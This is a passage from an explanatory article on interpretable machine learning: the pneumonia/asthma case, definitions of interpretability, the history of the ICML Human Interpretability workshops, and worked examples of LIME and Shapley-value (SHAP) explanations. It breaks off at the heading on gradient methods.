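# Interpretable Machine Learning: Building Understandable Models and Explaining Black Boxes

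## What makes a model interpretable, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand what a predictive model does. A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a guess at something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An algorithm chooses the function from a large family of candidates by searching for one that fits the training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. To make the result understandable, some researchers restrict the family so that any function the algorithm chooses will be simple or orderly enough to read. Others leave the family unrestricted and run a separate procedure afterwards to explain the chosen function.

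### The pneumonia model

An often-retold example comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks, which pass the features through layers of weighted sums, predicted best. A less accurate method learned if-then rules, and on one dataset it produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

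The rule was true of the records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that let such a model decide admissions would have sent home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care.

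The project went ahead with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. This model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the negative weight and change it. They also knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and therefore appeared to be at low risk. The claim that the networks had learned the asthma pattern is itself an inference from the rule learner. The 2015 paper uses the word "certainly" for this claim, while Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, uses "probably". No patients were harmed, because no hospital used the networks.

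Testing did not catch this problem. Developers test a model on cases held back from training, because it may have memorised the training cases and so look more accurate than it is. When Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, they trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who lived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their new model scored 0.857, the best of the five they compared, even though it contained the asthma pattern.

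The test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Asthmatics in the test set had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so a low predicted risk scored as a good prediction. Correcting the model's low risk estimate for asthmatics would, if anything, have lowered its test score. The model predicted the risk of death under the usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needed to know the risk of death if a patient was sent home. Caruana remarks that the same model is good for health insurers and needs correcting only before a hospital uses it for admissions.

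What exposed the pattern in 2015 was the form of the model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 heat maps. A prediction is made by reading a number off each graph and adding them all to the baseline. If the baseline risk is 10%, or −2.2 in log odds, a term that adds 1 to the log odds raises the risk to about 23%.

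A doctor who looks at the asthma graph can see that the predicted risk falls where it should rise. One fix is to delete the term or redraw it by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a 2022 paper on editing such models, sets the risk for asthmatic patients to average and calls this edit cautious because one could argue for a higher figure. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another fix, which is to add a feature for the care each patient received and retrain the model. The asthma term would then probably raise the predicted risk, as it should.

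The graphs also showed two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but left it for further investigation. Recognizing that a pattern is wrong takes medical knowledge, and someone with that knowledge can find the error by reading the model's graphs but not by looking at a test score.

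### Two kinds of black box

A model that people cannot follow is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the term covers both functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, and functions that are secret because a company owns them. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, is a black box because it is secret. Rudin judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

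A researcher studying a complicated but public model at least knows which features it uses and can take it apart, but may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Secrecy also gives owners a reason to make their models complicated, because outsiders can reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs.

### Transparency and its varieties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He sorted the meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training, whether or not its workings are clear.

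There are three kinds of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton noticed that this definition is ambiguous. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree ten questions deep has 1,024 end points, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind, but a person can work through any single prediction by answering only ten questions.

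*Decomposability* means that each part of the model makes intuitive sense on its own. This requires features that are themselves meaningful. A part can still mislead even when it seems to make sense. Lipton observes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but there was no such guarantee for deep networks.

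Contrary to common belief, linear models and rules are not always more interpretable than neural networks, because the answer depends on which meaning of interpretability is used. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Anyone can follow a list of five rules, but nobody can follow several thousand, and a linear model with a vast number of features is also too large to follow. Lipton argues that either may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Linear models still have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but to predict as well as a network they often need heavily engineered features, whose individual weights don't mean much to a reader.

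The additive models of Caruana and colleagues show that a model can be easy to read in parts but hard to simulate or grasp as a whole. Their pneumonia model has 56 graphs, each easy to read, but simulating it is tedious. Their second model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days and has over 4,000 terms. It has the same form, and every term is still a graph, but there are too many for anyone to take in at once.

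Lipton's categories are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, adopts them and caps the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. It also describes algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output, which is not quite what Lipton meant, so the meanings of the terms have shifted even among people who cite him.

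### Rudin's definition

Rudin comes at the matter from the designer's side. An interpretable model, for her, is usually one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people already know about the domain. A lender might insist that the predicted risk of default never fall as missed payments rise. A doctor might insist on a handful of features. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem: over all models f in a chosen family, minimise

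average loss of f on the training data + C × interpretability penalty of f

subject to any hard constraints. The loss measures how badly f fits, and C sets how much fit the designer will give up for a lower penalty. What goes into the penalty depends on the field.

Rudin argues that no single definition of interpretability works everywhere. For tables of meaningful features, the interpretability penalty usually rewards sparsity, which means having few rules, terms or features, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Sparsity is useless for photographs, because a classifier that used only six pixels would make no sense to anybody. A model for photographs might instead compare parts of the picture with parts of known examples. Rudin and colleagues compare this to predictive performance, which has dozens of measures, each suited to some problem, and nobody complains that it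 lacks a single definition.

This definition is so flexible that calling a model "interpretable" conveys little by itself. "Useful to someone", in particular, excludes almost nothing until one specifies who and for what. Rudin and colleagues concede that designers may not know at the outset which definition to use, and may need several rounds with domain experts to find it. Lipton demands that any claim of interpretability first fix a specific meaning. That demand is compatible with Rudin's definition and seems the right companion to it.

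Usage still varies from field to field. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), written for physicists, reserves "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to known science. Under these definitions, one could interpret the asthma term without being able to explain it. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations. The interpretability of an explanation depends on who receives it.

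### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. It may be a sentence, a picture, a list of influential features or a set of similar past cases. Lipton compares it to the way people explain their decisions, which may be quite distinct from the way they make them. Post-hoc explanation allows a model to remain complex, with no loss of accuracy, but the explanation may be misleading. In one system Lipton cites, researchers trained a second model to produce explanations resembling those that human players had given, so its explanations could be plausible without describing how the first model reached its decisions.

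Explanations can also be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single prediction. A readable model can supply both. Caruana and colleagues, for example, listed the six terms that added most to one patient's 93% predicted risk of returning to hospital, four of which were counts of hospital stays. This local explanation leaves out the model's other terms, but each number in it is one the model adds when computing the prediction.

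A common way to explain a black box is to fit a surrogate, a simple model trained on the black box's outputs to imitate it. The measure of its success is fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the black box's. For yes-or-no predictions, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. A straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding boundary quite well, but not the whole boundary. For this reason, a surrogate that covers only a small region can stay simple and still reach high fidelity, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) explains. Evaluators of local surrogates therefore measure fidelity in a neighbourhood of the case being explained.

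Fidelity measures only how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's, while faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that many papers use the two words interchangeably when they surveyed the literature for *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, but an example from Rudin shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and never receives race as an input. In the data she has worked with, race correlates with both, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule that mentions race. The surrogate would have high fidelity, but a judge who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Such gaps between fidelity and faithfulness are a large part of Rudin's case against explaining black boxes at all.

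High fidelity does not guarantee insight into the data either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities. In several cases, a surrogate matched its network closely but missed the network's predictive advantage, and it predicted the real outcomes worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

### What people want it for

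Lipton thinks the various demands for interpretability all arise because the score that training optimises leaves out something people care about. He lists five such things, which can conflict with one another.

Trust is the goal of interpretability that people mention most, and the hardest to define. If it means confidence that the model will usually be right, a good test score is enough, and nobody needs to read the model. It might instead mean knowing that the model errs only where a human would, which requires examining individual mistakes. Rudin and colleagues add that reading a model may well produce distrust, as it did with the asthma rule, and they consider this a good outcome.

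Some readers want causal hypotheses. The pneumonia model shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement explained the first jump, but warned that overfitting or an unmeasured variable could also have produced it. Seeing exactly how the model works gives these readers a hypothesis to test, but doesn't show whether it is true. Other readers want to know whether the model will work in new settings. As in the asthma example, this depends on whether its patterns will hold once people act on the predictions. To judge that, readers need to know which patterns the model relies on and how the data came about, but the model only contains information about the patterns.

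Someone who wants information to help with a decision may need much less. A doctor can benefit from seeing three similar past cases without learning anything about how the model works. Similar cases would be a poor answer to a defendant asking whether a risk score is fair. Lipton argues that an explanation meant to show that a model is fair has to give reasons a person can check and contest, and that accuracy figures offer little assurance of fairness.

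Even when two people both want a list of features, they should get different lists. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because acting on a false one wastes effort. The scientist would rather weed out mistakes from a long list than miss a real interaction.

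## What did the Human Interpretability in Machine Learning workshops set out to do?

Lipton presented his complaint about the word "interpretable" at the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), held in New York on 23 June 2016. The workshop was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main yearly meetings. Been Kim, then at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, organised it with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM. They wanted to bring together people who studied interpretable machine learning, and thought the time was right to do so.

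### Five meetings, one under another name

| Year | Place | Organisers | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New York | Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney | Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang, Hanna Wallach |
| 2017 | Sydney | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Adrian Weller | David Sontag, Tony Jebara, Pang Wei Koh |
| 2018 | Stockholm | Kim, Varshney, Weller (as editors of the proceedings) | Cynthia Rudin, Barbara Engelhardt, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg |
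| 2019 | Long Beach, California (joint event) | Kim, Varshney, Weller and seven others | James Philbin, Sanja Fidler, Bryan Catanzaro, Yisong Yue, Vittorio Ferrari |
| 2020 | Online | Kim, Varshney, Weller, Umang Bhatt, Amit Dhurandhar, Dennis Wei, Alice Xiang | Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz, Donald Rubin, Sandra Wachter, Li Xuchun |

The 2020 organisers called their meeting the fifth WHI because the fourth had been held in 2019 under another name. *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes that event, held on 14 June, as a joint effort between the fourth WHI and a workshop on interactive data analysis. The sessions on interpretability were an hour of contributed talks and a discussion of a California bill on pretrial release and detention. Most of the rest of the day was about systems that learn with people's help.

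The 2018 WHI meeting was part of a federation of four workshops on fairness, interpretability and explainability, according to *Workshops* (2018), the programme of IJCAI, a second AI conference held in Stockholm that week.

### The founding claim

The organisers wrote in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) that advances in large-scale optimisation and Bayesian inference had enabled the rise of black boxes such as deep learning. They added that these advances were "now also starting to be exploited" for "principled approaches" to large-scale interpretable machine learning.

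Researchers had become good at optimising networks with millions of weights, and they could put the same effort into searching an enormous number of possible rule lists for the best short one. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives every candidate model a probability before anyone looks at the data. It then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that model predicts the data. A designer who wants short rule lists can choose a prior that favours them.

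The organisers did not define "principled". In machine learning the word usually means that an algorithm follows from a stated objective or probability model, so that one can say what the best answer would be, even if finding it is hard. Rudin's recipe, which minimises loss plus a penalty for being hard to interpret, is principled in this sense. The Bayesian approach leads to much the same place. By Bayes' rule,

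−log P(model | data) = −log P(data | model) − log P(model) + constant

The first term on the right measures how badly the model fits, like a loss. The second is larger for models with lower prior probability, so it acts as the penalty. Finding the most probable model therefore means solving a problem of Rudin's form.

Readable models were much older. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics, used hundreds of hand-written rules and could show a doctor which ones it had applied. Ronald Rivest analysed decision lists, another name for rule lists, in 1987. In the 1990s, programs such as Ross Quinlan's C4.5 and William Cohen's RIPPER learned trees and rules from data. These programs were greedy: they added whichever condition helped most at each step, then pruned the result. This is fast, but an early choice can rule out the best overall model,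 and the user can't tell how much better another model of the same size might have been.

The rule learner in the pneumonia project dates from this period, and it predicted less accurately than the neural networks. If the WHI organisers were right, some shortfalls of this kind came from the way the algorithms searched for a model, not from the model's readable form. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published an early method for explaining black boxes in 1996. It fitted a decision tree to a trained neural network's outputs, and the tree would now be called a surrogate model.

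Two contributions in ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) illustrate the organisers' aims. Tansey, Thomason and Scott wanted to predict a quantity from a small number of features where linear and additive models did poorly. Their method divides the space of features into blocks, predicts one constant value within each block, and fits all the values jointly by convex optimisation. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so the solver cannot get stuck on a poor one. They compared the method with CART, a classic greedy tree learner, and CRISP, a newer rival, using a measure of the trade-off between complexity and accuracy and a study with human participants. They judged their own method more powerful and more interpretable. It is a good example of "principled" but a weak one of "large-scale", since they designed it for problems with few features.

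Valera, Pradier and Ghahramani used a Bayesian model that describes each object in a dataset by hidden yes-or-no features, which are easier to read than hidden quantities. The model infers from the data how many features it needs. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of objects, so the method does address scale. But it is a tool for exploring data, and it does little to show whether a readable model can predict as well as a black box.

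In *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, their announcement for the ICML workshop in Sydney, the organisers pointed to doctors, judges and business executives who make grave decisions with the help of predictive models. They wrote that black boxes often predict superbly but offer such people "little comfort", and concluded that the field must develop methods that produce interpretable models with excellent accuracy. This is stronger than their position in 2016, which was only that the tools for building readable models had arrived. Their argument favours readable models, although they also invited work on interpreting black boxes.

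In 2020, Weller, Xiang and colleagues repeated the founding claim nearly word for word in *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*. They still wrote that researchers were "now also starting" to exploit the advances, four years after the first announcement, probably because the organisers reused their text. They added that interpretability connects machine learning with research on machine reasoning and planning.

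### What the papers were about

The organisers intended WHI to bring together different approaches to interpretability. Their 2016 announcement listed interpretable algorithms, post-hoc interpretation of black boxes and visual analytics, which uses interactive graphics to examine data and models. The papers in the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) were also varied. Su and colleagues learned two-level Boolean rules, which join simple conditions with "and" and "or". Ribeiro and colleagues argued for model-agnostic explanation, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Goodman and Flaxman wrote about European law and a "right to explanation", and Lipton criticised loosely defined concepts.

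Later proceedings focus more on explanation. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) contains nine papers. Only the two by Tansey and Valera and their colleagues build readable models in the sense of the founding claim. Four analyse classifiers or other systems from the outside, one offers a dataset for training question-answering systems to give explanations, and two discuss what interpretability and transparency are.

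The Stockholm collection, *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Weller, 2018), was larger, with 17 papers. Judging by their titles, ten propose, apply or test ways of explaining black boxes. Two build readable models, one using decision trees with neural components and the other varied sets of rules. Four are about users, purposes or theory, and one is about discovery in large collections of images.

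| Approach | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable models | 2 | 2 |
| Explaining black boxes, or testing explanations | 4 | 10 |
| People, purposes and concepts | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Some of these papers could fit in another row, and 26 short workshop papers are a poor sample of a research field. Still, the founding claim was about readable models, but by 2018 about one in eight accepted papers covered them. The invited talks gave them a little more attention. Rudin, for instance, spoke in Stockholm about recent algorithms for interpretable models.

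Researchers who explain models too large to read had also adopted the ideal of principled methods. At the 2017 meeting, Lundberg and Lee showed that the usual ways of scoring features in ensembles of trees were inconsistent, because a feature's score could go down when a developer changed the model to rely more on it. As the organisers had asked, they reasoned from a stated standard, setting out the properties a score should have and giving a fast, exact way to compute scores with those properties.

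A few contributors questioned the premises of the workshop. Dhurandhar and colleagues defined interpretability relative to a target model, which need not be a human. Weller reviewed settings in which transparency can do harm. Jebara, describing work at Netflix, warned that an accurate predictive model may become inaccurate once someone intervenes on its inputs. This is the problem with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. He proposed learning causal models and reported that these are sometimes simpler too, because they ignore spurious relationships.

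By 2018, some contributors were testing explanation methods as well as inventing them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola studied the methods' robustness, and Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark for them. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach studied whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it.

### From methods to practice

The 2017 announcement listed ten topics, including rules, additive models, causality, debugging, the interpretation of black boxes, ways of quantifying interpretability, and the psychology of how people learn concepts. The organisers kept all ten, with small changes of wording, in their call for papers for ICML's *Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2020). They added experience of deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models that auditors can check, and interdisciplinary work on transparency.

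All three additions concern what happens once a method is used outside research, and the organisers gave the year a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice". They asked for work on the needs of particular groups, such as lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals. The 2020 speakers fit this focus. The organisers announced Kortz from Harvard Law School, Wachter from the Oxford Internet Institute, Li from Singapore's financial regulator, the statistician Rubin and the computer scientist Doshi-Velez. For the earlier workshop in New York, they had invited an economist, Athey, and a psychologist, Feldman, alongside computer scientists.

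### Successors

The 2020 meeting seems to have been the last under the WHI name, but by then many other venues covered the subject. The conference then called NIPS held a workshop in 2016 titled *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*. The WHI organisers hoped to build readable models at scale, while the NIPS workshop focused on what people could learn from complex models that already predicted well. For example, they could study a model of crime to understand what drives crime. A European series, whose third edition was *AIMLAI'20* (2020), divided the field much as WHI had, into "natively interpretable" algorithms and explanation layers on top of black boxes.

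Workshops at ICML divided the agenda by application. A workshop on interpretability for scientific discovery met online on the same day as the last WHI. Human in the Loop Learning, the joint event of 2019, had a second edition without the WHI organisers. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare (IMLH)* later brought together machine learning researchers and clinicians, and addressed the old problem of defining interpretability, specifically for medicine.

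In 2025 ICML hosted a workshop on actionable interpretability. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) draw on its discussions to argue that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not methods. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a human decision that nobody would have made without the insight. They grade work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the researchers have shown that the action helps.

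Orgad and colleagues give examples of existing work that does well on both counts, though they admit that such cases are a small fraction of the literature. In one, researchers traced which training demonstrations were harming a robot's performance and got state-of-the-art results from 33% of the original data. In another, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

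They blame this partly on incentives, because a paper can be accepted for a new method without showing that the method is useful. At the 2025 workshop, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This is weak evidence because one reviewer's opinion was enough, though one might expect better from people submitting to a workshop on this theme. Stronger evidence comes from a benchmark on steering language models, in which plain prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods. Another obstacle, which better incentives would not remove, is that most current methods need direct access to a network's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a model that its owner keeps secret.

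Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name a specific problem and an audience, propose a concrete action, carry it out where possible, and test it on realistic models and data. Above all, they want researchers to compare it with ordinary alternatives such as prompting, not just with other interpretability methods.

Whether an insight meets this standard can depend on how success is measured. The pneumonia model's asthma graph easily meets Orgad and colleagues' definition, since it leads a doctor to correct the model. But the correction would not improve the test score, so a researcher who measured success by that score would count the insight as a failure. The definition allows improved safety as an outcome, so a researcher could use a better measure, but someone with medical knowledge still has to choose it.

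David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research, objects that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues do not dispute this, and they regard exploratory work as necessary. They want the field to track actionability without demanding it of every paper immediately. This makes their proposal easier to accept, but they do not say how long a line of research may remain exploratory before its lack of results should count against it.

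## How do post-hoc methods explain a black-box model?

Most post-hoc methods explain a black box by changing its input and recording how its output changes. They differ in the changes they make and in the form of the explanation, which may be a weight for each feature, a rule, or an altered input that would have led to a different decision.

A very small model helps in comparing them. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two yes/no features, *a* for having a steady job and *b* for owning a home:

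f(a, b) = 2a + b + 4ab

An applicant with neither a job nor a home scores 0, one with only a job scores 2, one with only a home scores 1, and one with both scores 7. This formula is simple enough that we can easily check whether an explanation of it is good. The 4ab term is awkward to explain because it adds 4 points only when an applicant has both. A feature attribution gives each feature a single number for its share in the prediction, so it has to divide those 4 points between a and b.

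### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a surrogate to the model's behaviour near that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with these steps:

1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many variants of the input by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
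3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using at most K parts, and return its weights.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g, from a family of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

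Here x is the case to explain, z is a variant of it, and z′ lists which parts of the variant are on or off. The loss L measures how badly the surrogate matches the black box. The proximity term πₓ gives more weight to variants closer to x, as measured by the distance D, and σ sets how fast that weight falls with distance. The complexity term Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K nonzero weights and infinite for a larger one. This has the same form as Rudin's formula for interpretable models, except that the loss measures misfit to the black box instead of the data. An exact search for the best K parts would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then refit the weights.

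If LIME tries all four combinations of job and home once for the applicant who scores 7, and weights them equally, the best surrogate is −1 + 4a + 3b. If each switched-off feature halves a variant's weight, the surrogate becomes roughly −1.8 + 4.7a + 3.7b. With a very small σ, the coefficients of a and b approach 6 and 5. The user chooses σ, and nothing in the lender's formula makes one choice correct. The surrogate also may not match the prediction it explains, since the equally weighted one gives this applicant 6 points instead of 7.

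Even so, LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with the asthma pattern, the test score could not reveal the problem.

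LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", switching patches on and off will not reveal the reason. If the model's output is strongly non-linear even close to the case, no linear surrogate will approximate it well. Users can at least measure the surrogate's fidelity on the variants and report it with the explanation.

### The case for leaving the box closed

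*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), presented at the first WHI workshop, defends model-agnostic methods such as LIME. It argues that treating the model as a black box is better than restricting developers to interpretable models.

Their main reason for using an explainer that never looks inside the model was accuracy, since developers can then use whatever model predicts best. To judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, a model has to handle a huge vocabulary and interactions such as negation, and they doubted that any short set of rules, decision tree or additive model could do this well. They had the same doubt about images and audio.

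They also pointed out that readers differ. In the literature they cite, one user found 41 rules overwhelming, while another analysed 29,050. A separate explainer can give one person three weights and another a counterfactual, whereas a readable model comes in only one form. The explainer can also use different features from the model. For example, it can report its results in words even when a language model works on word embeddings, as many do, which are long lists of numbers standing for words. A developer can also replace the model without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and can compare two candidate models in the same format.

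Ribeiro and colleagues admitted that local explanations of a flexible model may contradict one another, because the model can use a feature differently depending on the other features. They also acknowledged that users can correct a readable model more easily than a black box, and that some fields may need exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons. They accepted that a readable model may be the better choice where it predicts as well as a black box using a few well-made features.

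That last concession matters because the argument from accuracy rests on text, images and audio. It applies much less to tables of medical or loan records, and Caruana's pneumonia model had just scored best of five on such a table. The other advantages don't depend on any loss of accuracy, but they are mostly about convenience. Outsiders can also apply a model-agnostic method to a secret model, as long as its owner lets them submit test cases, an advantage the workshop paper does not stress.

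### SHAP and the Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. His method adds members one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in earnings, and averages each member's credit over every possible order of joining. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used the idea to explain predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing Shapley values. This use of Shapley values became much better known through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP as a common framework for six earlier methods, including LIME.

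For the applicant with a job and a home, there are only two orders. Start from an applicant with neither, who scores 0:

| Order | Credit to a (job) | Credit to b (home) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job first, then home | 2 − 0 = 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 |
| Home first, then job | 7 − 1 = 6 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Whichever feature comes second collects all 4 points from 4ab, so on average each gets 2 of them. In general, for a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature j is

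φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out j. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before j.

The values always satisfy

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − v(∅)

so they add up to the gap between the prediction and the starting point. This property is usually called completeness, though Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. They also prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy it together with two other conditions.

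Shapley values can leave out a lot about a model, even though completeness makes them look like a full account. A lender with the simpler formula 4a + 3b would give this applicant the same score of 7 and the same Shapley values, 4 and 3. If the applicant sold the house, the simpler formula would give 4 points and the original only 2. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which formula the lender used.

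### What it means to remove a feature

In the lender's model, a missing feature simply becomes 0. A patient's age has no such natural value, so anyone who computes Shapley values for a real model has to decide what v(S) means. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on fast Shapley explanations, lists three popular choices. The baseline approach fills in a fixed reference value. The other two average over many possible values, and they differ in where the values come from:

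marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a method explains a prediction for an 86-year-old man by removing the pregnancy feature. Marginal removal draws values of that feature from all patients, so the model sometimes has to predict for a pregnant 86-year-old man. Conditional removal draws values only from patients who resemble him in the remaining features, none of whom are pregnant.

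Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to show how much the choice between marginal and conditional removal matters. A model has two inputs, returns the value of x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is therefore ½, so when both inputs are 1, the explanation must account for an output ½ above average. Marginal removal attributes all of this difference to x₁. Conditional removal attributes ¼ to each input, even though the model ignores x₂, because x₁ can be worked out from x₂.

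Janzing and colleagues consider using the conditional average a plain mistake. They argue that an explanation should show what would happen if someone changed some of the model's inputs and left the others alone, which is what the marginal average measures. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal one because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal average should have been the definition.

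Marginal Shapley values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *shapr* attributes this partly to the implausible feature combinations on which the model has to predict. For example, a model never trained on pregnant old men may output almost anything for them, and those outputs go into the average.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are right in general. They tried both on credit risk and on a problem in biology, and each did better on one of the two problems. Their position seems the most sensible. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses race needs marginal values, because conditional values could attribute predictions to race even if the model doesn't use it. A biologist who wants to know which genes carry information about a disease may prefer conditional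 values, since a gene can be informative even when the model relied on a related one instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes these two approaches as by far the most common in practice, so readers need to know which one produced a chart labelled "SHAP values" before they can interpret it.

Computing the values exactly takes one v(S) for every subset of the features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples some of the subsets and fits a linear surrogate to the results, much as LIME does, but with different weights:

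π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features switched on, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many from M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at the input and at the starting point. For the lender, this means the intercept must be 0 and the two weights must add up to 7. Of all such pairs, 4 and 3 come closest to the scores for a job alone (2) and a home alone (1), so the regression recovers the Shapley values. When LIME or Kernel SHAP uses a random sample, its weights also have sampling error, which later researchers have tried to estimate.

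### Gradient methods

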